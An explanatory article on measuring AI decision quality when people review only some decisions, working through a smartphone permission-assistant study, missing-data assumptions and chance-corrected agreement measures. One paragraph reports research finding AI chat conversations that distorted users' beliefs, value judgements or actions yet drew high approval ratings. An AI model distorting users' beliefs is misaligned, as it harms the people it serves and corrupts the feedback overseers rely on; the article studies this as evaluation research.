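# Scoring an AI's decisions when people have reviewed only some of them

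## What is being measured when people review only some of an AI's decisions?

An adjusted agreement score estimates how often an AI system decides rightly on people's behalf. Evaluators use it when they know what people would have chosen for themselves, but people have later reviewed only a small part of the AI's decisions, mostly those that differed from the person's own choice. The score counts every match with the person's choice as a success. It also counts a fraction of all mismatches as successes, equal to the fraction of reviewed mismatches in which people sided with the AI. The percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which decisions people reviewed and what they meant by "right".

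AI systems increasingly make decisions that people used to make one at a time. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that its programming tool now uses an automated check by default to allow or block the AI agent's actions, each of which users used to approve themselves. Few users will review all of the check's decisions.

### Four groups of decisions

An AI assistant can handle app permissions on a smartphone. When an app asks for the camera, microphone, location or contact list, the assistant allows or denies the request based on what the owner has told it about their attitude to privacy. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) tested such an assistant in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* and scored it this way.

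To evaluate the assistant, researchers ask phone owners to decide the same requests themselves, before they learn what it chose. Where the two choices match, the decision is an agreed decision; where they differ, it is a disagreed decision. Later, owners give an explicit verdict on some of the assistant's decisions, which makes those decisions reviewed. All others are unreviewed. With invented numbers for 1,000 decisions, the result might look like this:

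| | Reviewed | Unreviewed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 35 | 665 | 700 |
| Disagreed | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The evaluator knows most about the 100 reviewed disagreements, because each has two human judgements, made at different times, to compare with the AI's. Nobody resolved the 200 unreviewed disagreements. The 665 unreviewed agreed decisions each have one human judgement, which matches the AI's, and nobody has checked whether both were wrong.

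### Three meanings of "right"

A weather app asks for the contact list. The owner taps "allow" out of habit, and the assistant denies the request. If "right" means matching the owner's first choice, the assistant was wrong. But the owner may change their mind after learning that the app doesn't need contacts to give a forecast, and then the denial matches what they think after reflection. The denial may also satisfy an outside standard, such as a rule that an app gets only what its task requires. The reference standard is the best available check that is independent of both the AI and the person's first choice.

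The three can also differ in other ways. Someone might refuse a maps app access to their location because they would rather type in the address, and stand by the refusal after hearing every argument. That refusal is a considered preference, but an outside rule might mark it as an error. Counting more decisions will not settle whether the rule or the person's preference should prevail.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, draws a similar distinction between AI that follows people's revealed preferences and AI that follows their ideal preferences or their interests. *Position* (2024), drawing on Gabriel, defines revealed preferences as what a person's behaviour shows they prefer, informed preferences as what they would want if they were rational and informed, and interests as what is objectively best for them. Informed preferences match the three meanings least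 closely, because an owner who has just read two sentences of explanation from the assistant knows more than before but hardly meets the definition's standard of being rational and informed.

People's first choices differ from their considered ones for ordinary reasons. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) points out that people on online platforms often choose mindlessly or shortsightedly, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that preferences may also rest on wrong information or harm the person who holds them. This applies to permissions too. In the study by Groschupp and colleagues, participants denied only 55% of the requests that they should have denied under the researchers' own rule.

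Reflection does not always bring people closer to an outside standard either. In the *(De)Noise* (2024) experiment, people made estimates about apartments, and every kind of second look changed their answers. Accuracy improved only when they reviewed well-chosen pairs of apartments or had a machine's advice. Many decisions also have no outside standard. Groschupp and colleagues wrote 27 scenarios for permission requests and could set an expected answer for 12; the other 15 depended on personal preference.

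Four letters keep these distinctions in order. The initial agreement rate, *a*, is the share of decisions in which the AI's choice matched the person's first choice. Among agreed decisions, *c* is the share in which the AI was right by whichever standard the evaluator has stated, and *d* is the same share among disagreed decisions. The true quality, *q*, is the share of all the AI's decisions that are right by that standard:

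q = ac + (1 − a)d

If the standard is the person's first choice, every agreed decision is right by definition and every disagreed one is wrong, so *c* is 1, *d* is 0, and *q* equals *a*. Under either of the other standards, someone has to find out what *c* and *d* are. In the invented table, *a* is 0.7. If the assistant were right in 95% of the agreed decisions and half of the disagreed ones, *q* would be 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 81.5%. Most of the reviews in the table are of disagreements, but agreed decisions are the larger group, so a ten-point error in *c* shifts *q* by seven points, while the same error in *d* shifts it by only three.

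### Who chose first

The letter *a* applies only if the person chose before seeing what the AI chose. A match then means that two judgements agree and were at least made separately, even if the assistant could use the owner's privacy preferences. In many products, though, the AI acts or recommends first, and the person then lets the decision stand or reverses it.

A decision that stands in this way is weaker evidence, because the person may have followed the AI's lead or never looked. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspects that many of them click by reflex. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people who had AI help in checking default judgments (court rulings against a party who never responded) were slightly prone to over-rely on wrong recommendations. Entering such approvals in the "agreed" row changes what *a* means,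 even though the formula stays the same.

### How partial feedback arises

In a study, the researcher chooses which decisions people review. Groschupp and colleagues showed each participant up to eight of the assistant's decisions with its reasons, mixing agreed and disagreed ones where possible, and asked whether the participant agreed. That is a small number per person, but it includes verdicts on agreed decisions, which most other kinds of feedback rarely provide.

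Outside studies, people mostly choose for themselves which decisions to review. An owner whose video call has no sound because the AI blocked the app's microphone goes into the settings and restores access. This is an override, a person's reversal of an AI decision that they have seen, and it shows that the owner noticed the decision, disliked it and thought it worth the trouble of changing. If the AI wrongly lets an app read the contact list, nothing stops working, so the owner may never notice. Appeals are skewed in a similar way. Someone whom an institution has refused a benefit can ask for a review, which a third party then decides, but few people appeal against a mistake in their own favour.

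Chat products collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Anthropic cautions that the people who click may not be representative of its users, and that the clicks probably over-represent both extremes because people tend to flag conversations that stand out. A click also reflects how the user felt at the time. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations that had the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic reports that the rates fell below average where users appeared to have acted on the AI's value judgements or scripts, but stayed high among users who had adopted false beliefs. These were different conversations, none rated twice, so the contrast only hints at how people's verdicts change once they have lived with a decision.

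People also correct a chatbot in their next message. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to sort such corrections, and it classified 47.9% of them as applying to every user who might ask the same question. A human annotator checked 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86.1%. The other corrections can be matters of taste, as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and afterwards says that it should have been vegan. The recipe was wrong for that user but good by any outside standard, so an evaluator who logs the complaint as an error is implicitly defining "right" as what that user wanted.

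Sometimes a person looks at a whole batch of decisions and fixes one. Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, analysed this arrangement mathematically. In their model, an expert sees a handful of a machine's answers, accepts them if all are correct, and otherwise chooses one wrong answer to correct. The expert may well choose the most glaring error, so the corrections are not a random sample of the errors, and the other answers in that batch remain unjudged. They also assume that acceptance means every answer in the batch was right. This may hold for a conscientious biologist checking a family tree of six species, but I doubt it holds for a phone owner scrolling through a week's permissions.

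### Why silence is ambiguous

*SURF* (Selective Use of useR Feedback; Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an office email. A classifier mislabels a message, and the recipient is too busy to correct it. If the system counts no response as agreement, it records the wrong label as correct and may later train on its own mistake.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 10 messages in 100 and the recipient corrects 4 of them. If every uncorrected label is counted as correct, the classifier's measured accuracy is 96%, but its true accuracy is 90%. The classifier appears more accurate when the recipient corrects fewer of its mistakes.

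As a remedy, Lockhart and colleagues proposed estimating how often each user is too busy to respond. A user who leaves labels alone even where other evidence suggests they are wrong is probably not looking, so that user's silence should count as no answer. Silence from someone who usually corrects such labels is better evidence of agreement. The researchers tested the idea on simulated users and images of handwritten digits. As the simulated users grew busier, the standard methods recovered fewer of the true labels, while SURF mostly kept its accuracy, though it did poorly when users were often wrong and the classifier seldom was. Between 5 and 15 users saw each image. A permission assistant usually has only one owner to ask, so it has far less evidence to compare a silence with.

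### Three ways for verdicts to be missing

Statisticians treat an absent verdict as missing data and ask what determined the review probability, the chance that a given decision gets a review.

Verdicts are missing completely at random when the chance that a decision is reviewed doesn't depend on the decision. For example, if an assistant asks its owner about one in fifty of its decisions, chosen at random, the reviewed decisions are a fair sample of the rest.

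"Missing at random" is a confusing name for a looser condition. The chance that a decision is reviewed can depend on recorded facts about it, but among decisions that share those facts, it can't depend on whether the decision was right. Suppose the assistant asks about one camera request in ten and one calendar request in a hundred, chosen at random within each type. Camera requests will be overrepresented in the reviews, but the evaluator can calculate a separate approval rate for each type and weight it by that type's true share of all decisions. This correction works only if some decisions of every type are reviewed. If nobody reviews any agreed decisions, no weighting will produce a value for *c*.

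Verdicts are missing not at random when the chance of review depends on whether the decision was right, even among decisions that look alike in the records. Owners complain when a wrong denial ruins a video call, but not when a denial did no harm. Suppose the assistant was right in 100 of 200 disagreements, and owners commented on 40 of its wrong decisions and 10 of its right ones. The approval rate on review, meaning the share of reviewed disagreements in which the reviewer sided with the AI, is then 20%, while *d* is 50%. An evaluator would see the same 50 verdicts if owners had commented at random and the assistant had been right in only 20% of disagreements, so the evaluator cannot tell from the verdicts alone which happened.

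Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, place clicks on AI products in this last category because dissatisfied users are more likely to respond. A basic correction sorts conversations by topic and assumes that, within a topic, whether a user gives feedback is unrelated to quality, so the verdicts are missing at random once the topic is known. They call this assumption strong, though weaker than the one behind a plain average of the clicks. They cite a deployed system whose quality was 34% by the plain average and 83% by a corrected estimate. The higher figure comes from their own earlier publication and is not a direct count of good answers, so the gap is better evidence of how much the choice of assumption matters than of how well the system worked.

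## How is an adjusted agreement score calculated?

To calculate an adjusted agreement score, an evaluator needs the initial agreement rate and the approval rate on review. The evaluator must also assume that people would have judged the unreviewed disagreements as they judged the reviewed ones. Groschupp and colleagues (November 2025, revised May 2026), who tested the permission assistant, report such scores for four kinds of request and give enough figures for a reader to redo the calculation.

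The assistant they scored ran on GPT-4o, an old model that OpenAI (2026) scheduled for removal from ChatGPT in February 2026. A newer model might choose better, but an evaluator would score it the same way.

### How the study collected choices and verdicts

The researchers recruited English speakers in the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Of the 393 who finished, 307 passed the checks for careless or AI-written answers. Each participant first wrote a privacy statement, either on a form or in conversation with a chatbot. It covered how comfortable they were sharing personal information, what they would give up for convenience, which information they considered sensitive and what made them trust someone with it. Half of them spent eight minutes or less on the statement.

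Participants then decided on permission requests from popular Android apps. Thirty-six requests per person named only the app and the permission, such as Uber and the calendar; these are the "no-scenario" requests. Another 16 came with a sentence or two about the situation, drawn from 27 scenarios of three types:

- Six *essential* requests were for something the app could not work without, as when WhatsApp asks for the camera because the user has started a video call.
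- Six *sensitive* requests had no good reason behind them. In one, Instagram asks for the camera after the user likes a post.
- Fifteen *discretionary* requests were for optional extras. Netflix, for example, offers to adjust its volume to the noise in the room if it may use the microphone.

The researchers expected people to allow the essential requests and deny the sensitive ones, and those expected answers serve as a baseline. The discretionary and no-scenario requests have no such baseline.

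Participants could also answer that they were not sure or, in the scenarios, that they would never be in that situation. The researchers excluded these answers because they gave no choice to compare with the assistant's. That left 14,682 decisions, 10,472 of them on no-scenario requests.

While each participant was deciding, GPT-4o decided the same requests on the basis of the privacy statement. It matched the participant's choice in 70.42% of cases, compared with 66.49% for the same model without the statements. Participants' later reviews of the assistant's decisions produced 1,446 verdicts, but 148 of them were on requests that the participant had not decided at first. The other 1,298 look like this:

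| First choice compared with the assistant's | Verdicts | Sided with the assistant | Rejected its decision | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice | 539 | 99.44% | 0.37% | 0.19% |
| One allowed, the other denied | 611 | 48.61% | 42.06% | 9.33% |
| One allowed, the other allowed once | 148 | 77.03% | 18.92% | 4.05% |

Participants almost never objected to a decision that matched their own. When the assistant's decision contradicted theirs, they changed their minds and accepted it nearly half the time, and more often when it was stricter than theirs.

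In scenarios involving the microphone, camera or location, people could choose to allow access just once. For most of their analysis, the researchers treated "allow" and "allow once" as the same choice, so the 148 cases in the bottom row count as agreements in the initial agreement rate. Participants still rejected the assistant's decision in almost a fifth of them. How finely an evaluator divides the options therefore affects *a* before any feedback comes in.

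### From 70.98% to 86.90%

As a formula, the adjusted agreement score, *s*, is:

s = a + (1 − a) × approval rate

For no-scenario requests, the assistant and the participant agreed in 70.98% of cases and disagreed in 29.02%. Participants reviewed 195 of those disagreements and sided with the assistant in 107, an approval rate of 54.87%. The formula applies this rate to all the disagreements, reviewed or not, which counts another 15.92% of all decisions in the assistant's favor. Adding this to the 70.98% agreement rate gives a score of 86.90%.

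There were roughly 3,000 disagreements on no-scenario requests, so each of the 195 verdicts stands for about 16 cases. Groschupp and colleagues state the assumption this requires, that "the gathered feedback generalizes to all decisions". However, participants did not review a simple random sample of the assistant's decisions.

They calculated a second score for the essential and sensitive requests. It uses the same formula, but the approval rate gives way to the share of disagreements in which the assistant chose the baseline answer. Their full results are:

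| Requests | Decisions | Initial agreement | Approval on review | Score from feedback | Match with baseline | Score from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scenario | 10,472 | 70.98% | 54.87% | 86.90% | none | none |
| Discretionary | 2,308 | 65.94% | 41.14% | 79.95% | none | none |
| Essential | 921 | 91.42% | 36.00% | 94.50% | 88.61% | 99.02% |
| Sensitive | 981 | 55.25% | 52.74% | 78.85% | 85.42% | 93.48% |

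Calculating the baseline columns requires no assumption about unreviewed disagreements, because a request has the same expected answer whether or not anyone reviewed the decision. The calculation still counts every agreed decision as right, although the baseline could have been used to check those too.

On sensitive requests, the two scores are 78.85% and 93.48%, about 15 points apart. Both are for the same assistant and start from the same 55.25% agreement, so the whole gap comes from who settles the disagreements. Participants sided with the assistant in 52.74% of the disagreements they reviewed, while the baseline favoured it in 85.42% of all disagreements. Disagreements made up 44.75% of decisions, so this 32.68-point difference changes the score by 0.4475 × 32.68, or 14.6 points.

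Neither score corrects the other, because the participants' feedback and the baseline reflect different standards. Groschupp and colleagues report a success rate of "79% to 99%" in their conclusion. The lower figure is the feedback-based score on sensitive requests and the upper is the baseline-based score on essential ones, so the range combines two standards for a right decision as well as different kinds of request.

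### One figure for the whole study

The paper gives no overall adjusted score, but there are two obvious ways to calculate one. An evaluator could multiply the overall share of disagreements by the 48.61% approval rate from the 611 verdicts, then add the result to the overall agreement of 70.42%, which gives 84.8%. The evaluator could also average the four feedback-based scores, weighting each by its number of decisions, which gives 85.7%.

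The results differ because no-scenario requests, where approval was highest, make up about 70% of all disagreements but only 195 of the 611 reviewed ones. Weighting by category corrects that imbalance, but it doesn't correct for differences between reviewed and unreviewed cases within a category. The evaluator still has to assume that the reviewed no-scenario disagreements resemble the other 2,800 or so.

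The researchers' other stated limitations mostly concern the first choices, and so affect *a*. Because the decisions were hypothetical, participants may have been careless, but they may also have paid more attention than they would to a real request that interrupted them. Some participants also reported the permissions on their own phones. The study asked about 472 permissions that they had granted there, and they allowed 365 of them (77.33%). This is decent evidence that the choices were realistic, but it covers only permissions they had granted, because Android does not distinguish a permission that someone has denied from one that no app has requested. The researchers also caution that people in other countries may have different privacy norms, that language models can give inconsistent answers, and that they did not test apps that try to manipulate the assistant.

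### The same calculation in other fields

Researchers who test AI against human-labelled data often do something similar. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, asked two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether summaries of news articles contained claims that the articles didn't support. When both models matched the existing human label, the researchers took the label as true. When at least one differed, two people judged the case again after seeing the label and the models' reasons. In one dataset with 242 such conflicts, the two people judged the first 100, and the researchers assumed the remaining 142 would follow the same pattern.

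Some researchers describe the adjusted score more cautiously. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares AI systems that grade other models' answers, replaces the original labels only on items that a person has rechecked, and calls the corrected figure "a sensitivity analysis, not a new accuracy". In medicine, this practice is called discrepant resolution. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against it because it gives biased estimates.

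### Where the error comes from

Subtracting the true quality, *q*, from the score gives the error:

s − q = [a + (1 − a) × approval rate] − [ac + (1 − a)d]

Collecting the terms that contain *a* and those that contain (1 − a) gives:

s − q = a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(approval rate − d)

The first term, a(1 − c), is the share of all decisions in which the AI and the person made the same choice and were both wrong. The score counts these as successes. This term is never negative, so it can only make the score too high.

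Evaluators who recheck only disagreements cannot measure how often the model and the human annotators made the same mistake. For *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025), researchers reread 46 cases in which models and annotators had classified an argument differently. They found that many of the errors were the annotators' and concluded that GPT-4o's real accuracy might be 91%. They could "only speculate" that models and annotators very rarely made the same mistake, reasoning that cases of agreement are probably easier. But in a few of the 46 cases, both sides were wrong in different ways, so some arguments were difficult for both.

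The second term, (1 − a)(approval rate − d), is the share of decisions that were disagreements multiplied by the gap between how often reviewers sided with the AI and how often the AI was right. It can be positive or negative. Reviewers can cause a gap by judging on something other than the stated standard. For example, they may be persuaded by a well-written reason for a bad decision, or stick to their first choice out of pride. Even if every verdict is sound, there can be a gap if the reviewed disagreements were easier or harder for the AI than the rest.

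The second term can be large. For the sensitive requests, the baseline gives a *d* of 85.42% and an approval rate of 52.74%, so this term lowers the feedback-based score by 14.6 points. The first term raises the score again, according to how many decisions the assistant and the participant both got wrong.

The second term can be negative, so the two can cancel out. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 decisions, *a* was 70%, *c* 95% and *d* 50%, and true quality was 81.5%. If reviewers side with the AI in 60 of the 100 disagreements they see, the score is 88%. Of the 6.5 points of error, 3.5 come from shared mistakes and 3 from generous reviewers. If they side with it in only 38, the score is 81.4%, almost exactly right, but the evaluator has overlooked 35 shared mistakes and underestimated the AI's record on disagreements by 12 points. A change in the reviewers' behavior alone would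 then make the score wrong again.

### Why the score cannot fall below initial agreement

The formula adds an amount to *a* that is never negative, so reviewing disagreements can't lower the AI's score below *a*. The score ranges from *a*, if reviewers reject every disagreed decision they see, to 100%, if they approve every one.

The formula doesn't use verdicts on agreed decisions. Participants gave 539 such verdicts on exact matches and rejected the assistant's choice in 0.37% of them.

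Feedback also has little effect on the score when the initial agreement rate is high. A ten-point change in the approval rate moves the score by 4.5 points on sensitive requests, where *a* is 55.25%, but by less than one point on essential requests, where *a* is 91.42%. Participants sided with the assistant least often on essential requests, in only 36% of the disagreements they reviewed, yet its feedback-based score there is the highest of the four. The baseline and the participants were also further apart on essential requests than on sensitive ones, by 53 points compared with 33, but the resulting scores on essential requests differ by only 4.5 points.

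The 195 real verdicts gave a score of 86.9%, compared with the 85.5% that coin tosses would give by approving half of the no-scenario requests. The higher figure mostly doesn't reflect the participants' endorsement of the assistant, because 71 of its 87 points don't depend on their verdicts.

Raw agreement is no longer a floor for the score once someone checks even a few agreed decisions. Atasoy and colleagues used two models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini, and sent a case to human judges if either model disagreed with the label. As a side effect, the judges checked some cases where the other model had agreed with it. In the smaller of their datasets, with 235 summaries, GPT-5 Mini had matched the original label 202 times, or 85.96%. The judges overturned the label in its favour in 16 cases. They also overturned the label in 6 cases where GPT-5 Mini had matched it and only Gemini had disagreed, so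 GPT-5 Mini lost credit for those. Its corrected accuracy was 212 out of 235, or 90.21%. An adjusted agreement score for GPT-5 Mini alone would have counted those 6 as correct, giving 92.8%. The judges did not review any summary on which both models agreed with the label.

### What to do with "not sure"

The formula needs an approval rate, but 9.33% of the verdicts on disagreements were neither approvals nor rejections. The no-scenario calculation, with feedback on 195 disagreements and 107 of them in the assistant's favour, suggests that Groschupp and colleagues kept the "not sure" answers in the total. That has the same effect as counting them as rejections. Using the overall agreement of 70.42% and all 611 verdicts, the alternatives work out as follows:

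| Treatment of "not sure" | Approval rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count as a rejection | 48.6% | 84.8% |
| Count as half an approval | 53.3% | 86.2% |
| Leave out | 53.6% | 86.3% |
| Count as an approval | 57.9% | 87.6% |

The adjusted score can vary by 2.8 points depending on how "not sure" answers are counted, which is 9.33% of the 29.58% of decisions that were disagreements. With the same share of "not sure" answers and an initial agreement rate of 50%, the range would be 4.7 points. Adding the privacy statements raised GPT-4o's agreement with participants by 3.9 points, so if two evaluators counted "not sure" answers differently, the difference could hide much of an improvement that size.

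How to treat "not sure" answers depends on what "right" means. Leaving them out means assuming that undecided people, if pressed, would have split as the others did. This is plausible when the question has a factual answer and the reviewer lacked the information to find it. If the standard is the person's own considered preference, "not sure" may accurately report that they have none, in which case the decision was neither right nor wrong. Counting "not sure" as a rejection gives a cautious figure for the assistant, but it records undecided people as disagreeing with the decision.

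Medical researchers face the same choice with unclear test results. The EQUATOR Network's reporting guideline *Indeterminate results* includes an example in which researchers counted every unclear result as an error by the test. Holmes, Hao and colleagues (2025) left such cases out in *RadOnc-GPT*. They tested an AI agent that reads hospital records to find out whether a patient's cancer has returned or the treatment has caused damage. Specialists rechecked only the 48 cases in which the agent and the existing label differed. They found 30 errors in the labels and 13 by the agent, and could not settle the other 5.

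In the largest of the three tasks, the agent looked for jawbone damage after radiotherapy in 233 patients. It matched the existing label in 197, an accuracy of 84.5%. Of the 36 disagreements, specialists decided 25 for the agent and 7 against it, and left 4 open. The researchers say they excluded those 4, which would make the agent right in 222 of 229 cases, or 96.9%. But the paper reports 95.2%, which is within a tenth of a point of 222 out of 233, the score if the open cases stay in the total and the agent gets no credit for them.

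A reader can spot this only because Holmes and colleagues print the counts for each outcome. Groschupp and colleagues give the share of "not sure" answers for all 611 disagreements but not for each kind of request, so readers can't work out from the paper how much the four published scores would change under a different rule.

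## Do kappa and other chance-corrected measures solve the problem?

In statistics, "adjusted agreement" usually means the raw agreement between two raters minus the matches expected from luck alone. The adjusted agreement score discussed here instead only adds to the initial agreement rate. Correcting for chance would lower the score and expose some agreement that luck could explain, but it uses only the two raters' first choices and ignores everything people said on review.

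### Three definitions of chance

The common coefficients share one formula. With *a* as the initial agreement rate and *e* as the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (a − e) / (1 − e)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means as much agreement as expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The coefficients use different formulas for *e*. In the table, *u* is the share of requests that the person denies, *v* is the share that the AI denies, and *m* is the average of the two.

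| Coefficient | Expected agreement, *e* | What counts as chance |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | uv + (1 − u)(1 − v) | Each side keeps its own rate of denials, but the choices on individual requests are unrelated |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2m(1 − m) | One or both sides guess on some requests, and guess less if nearly all the answers are the same |
| Prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) | 1/2 | Both sides toss a fair coin |

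Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, remains the best-known chance-corrected measure of agreement. If a person denies 60% of requests and an AI denies 70%, with no connection between their choices, both will deny 42% and both will allow 12%, so they will agree on 54% by chance. Kappa is their actual agreement above 54%, divided by the remaining 46%.

PABAK simplifies to 2a − 1, so it is raw agreement on a different scale.

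To derive AC1, Gwet (2008) assumes in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* that raters guess on some share of cases and that a guess matches the other rater half the time. Nobody can observe the share of guesses, so Gwet approximates it as 4m(1 − m), which is 1 when half of all answers are denials and 0 when every answer is the same. Halving it gives the *e* in the table. Gwet also assumes that every answer that isn't a guess is correct, which rules out cases where the AI and the person are both confident and both wrong.

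### The coefficients for the permission assistant

Groschupp and colleagues don't report these coefficients, but a reader can calculate them from the published rates. Across all 14,682 decisions, participants denied 56% of requests. In 10.43% of decisions the assistant allowed a request the participant had denied, and in 19.15% it denied a request the participant had allowed. They both denied 45.57% of requests and both allowed 24.85%, so they agreed on 70.4%, and the assistant denied 64.72% overall. Expected agreement is 0.56 × 0.6472 + 0.44 × 0.3528, or 51.8%, and kappa is (0.704 − 0.518) / (1 − 0.518), or about 0.39.

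The same steps give the other values:

| Requests | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.42% | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| No scenario | 70.98% | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Discretionary | 65.94% | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Essential | 91.42% | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Sensitive | 55.25% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The choice of coefficient makes no difference on discretionary requests, where both sides denied about half, but it changes the result greatly on essential requests. The 0.91 on essential requests is an AC1 value, so the label "almost perfect", which researchers often attach to kappa values above 0.8, does not apply to it. The 2025 guide *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying kappa's labels to AC1 because values of the two coefficients are not comparable.

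### High agreement, low kappa

The assistant allowed 98.81% of the essential requests, as the researchers' baseline required, yet its kappa was only 0.03. Kappa is low because participants also allowed most of these requests (92%). Two unrelated choosers with those rates would agree 91.17% of the time, and the observed agreement was only slightly higher, at 91.42%.

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this paradox and a second one in 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) illustrate both with invented cases in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Two raters who agree on 85 of 100 cases get a kappa of 0.70 if each says "yes" about half the time. If one says "yes" to 85 cases and the other to 90, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.32.

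The stranger paradox is that, for the same agreement rate, kappa can be higher when two raters differ more in how often they say "yes". Suppose two pairs of raters each agree on 60 cases in 100. In one pair, the raters say "yes" 60 and 70 times, and kappa is 0.13. In the other, they say "yes" 60 and 30 times, and kappa is 0.26. The second pair would match less often by chance, so the same 60 matches give a higher kappa. An AI that is much stricter than its user can therefore get a higher kappa than one that is about as strict as the user and agrees with them equally often.

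Byrt, Bishop and Carlin separated the two effects in 1993. Their prevalence index, *P*, is the share of cases in which both sides say "yes" minus the share in which both say "no". Their bias index, *B*, is the difference between the shares of the two kinds of disagreement. Kappa can then take this form:

kappa = (PABAK − P² + B²) / (1 − P² + B²)

A lopsided set of cases makes *P* large, which lowers kappa, and a difference in habits makes *B* large, which raises it. For the essential requests, PABAK and *P*² are both 0.828, so they cancel almost exactly, and most of the remaining kappa comes from the difference in habits.

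The result is also sensitive to small changes in the data. The counts behind the essential row are 840 requests that both sides allowed, 2 that both denied, 70 that only the participant denied and 9 that only the assistant denied. Using the paper's rounded denial rate of 8% instead of the exact 72 in 921 doubles kappa to 0.06. Erdmann, De Mast and Warrens warn in *Some common errors of experimental design, interpretation and inference in agreement studies* that kappa estimates typically have large standard errors when one answer dominates.

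In *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) argue that people often use kappa for a question it doesn't answer. In their example, scales that are off by half a kilogram are good enough to tell adults apart but not newborn babies, whose weights differ much less. Kappa likewise depends on how large the raters' errors are compared with how much the cases vary. A phone owner who wants to know how often the assistant will do what they would have done needs the plain agreement rate. Kappa suits a developer who wants to know whether the assistant can pick out the requests that an owner would refuse. The assistant could not do this for essential requests, where it refused 2 of the 72 that participants refused.

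### The agreement that chance correction exposes

The case for kappa is that raters can agree without exercising any judgement. The textbook chapter *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* describes an observer who always answers "no" and matches a colleague as often as a more discerning observer does, because the colleague often says "no". In *Reliability and measurement error*, two radiologists read 200 images and each calls 5 abnormal, with no overlap. They agree on 95% of the images, but on none that either called abnormal. Kappa for this pair is slightly below zero, which seems fair. AC1 is 0.95, because in Gwet's formula near-unanimous ratings imply that there was little guessing.

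An assistant that allowed every essential request would have a kappa of zero, even though it would have matched participants' decisions in 92.2% of cases, slightly more often than GPT-4o did when given their privacy statements.

The adjusted agreement score has the same weakness. Participants denied 60% of the no-scenario requests, so an assistant that denied everything would start from 60% agreement. Across all kinds of request, participants who had first allowed access accepted the assistant's denial in about 60% of the cases they reviewed. If they accepted blanket denials at the same rate, the assistant that denied everything would score 84%, compared with 86.9% for the real assistant. That assumption is generous, since blanket denials would probably come with worse reasons. Still, an evaluator who publishes an adjusted score should also publish what a fixed answer would have scored.

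### One figure for two kinds of decision

Medical laboratories often split agreement in two instead of correcting it for chance. Westgard, Garrett and Schilling (2020), in *Estimating Clinical Agreement for a Qualitative Test*, define positive percent agreement as the share of the comparison method's positive results that the new test also calls positive. Negative percent agreement is the same share for negative results. With the participant's first choice as the comparison and "allow" as the positive result, the permission study gives approximately these figures:

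| Requests | Positive agreement (participant allowed) | Negative agreement (participant denied) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 81% |
| No scenario | 51% | 84% |
| Discretionary | 66% | 66% |
| Essential | 99% | 3% |
| Sensitive | 15% | 88% |

The overall agreement of 70.42% does not show that the assistant reproduced four in five refusals but little more than half of the permissions. Allowing access that a user refused exposes data they wanted to keep private, while refusing access that they allowed stops an app from working.

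*Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output* (Biswas, 2016), a paper by a statistician at the US medical-device regulator, advises against using either overall agreement or kappa as the main measure. It recommends reporting separate rates for positive and negative cases. In one of its examples, a fifth of patients have a disease. One test detects 85% of ill patients and clears 75% of healthy ones. Another is useless because it gives a positive result to 5% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones. Both tests are right 77% of the time. Kappa would differ between those two tests, but it is about 0.45 both for a test that misses 30% of ill patients and for one that misses 1%, because the second raises more false alarms.

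The pair of percentages has drawbacks too. The 3% for essential requests is based on only 72 refusals, and the confidence interval Westgard and colleagues recommend runs from about 1% to 10%. The percentages also depend on whose choices serve as the comparison. De Vet and colleagues prefer a version that treats both raters alike. It divides twice the number of shared refusals by the two raters' combined total of refusals, which gives 5% for essential requests.

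### Coefficients in recent tests of AI

Researchers who write a systematic review first sort through thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which papers are relevant. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, compared nine language models on 34,528 such decisions from 24 published reviews. The original reviewers had included only 12% of the papers. In some reviews nearly every decision was the same, so a few mistakes would have brought kappa close to zero. Huotala et al. therefore measured agreement between models with AC1, which averaged 0.83.

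Still, the models missed about half of the papers that the human reviewers had included. Their accuracy looked high because most papers were irrelevant. GPT-4.1 mini made the right decision on about 90% of papers but missed 57% of the relevant ones, while GPT-4o was right on 84% and missed 34% of the relevant ones. A program that rejected every paper would have been right 88% of the time, and the AC1 between two such programs would be exactly 1.

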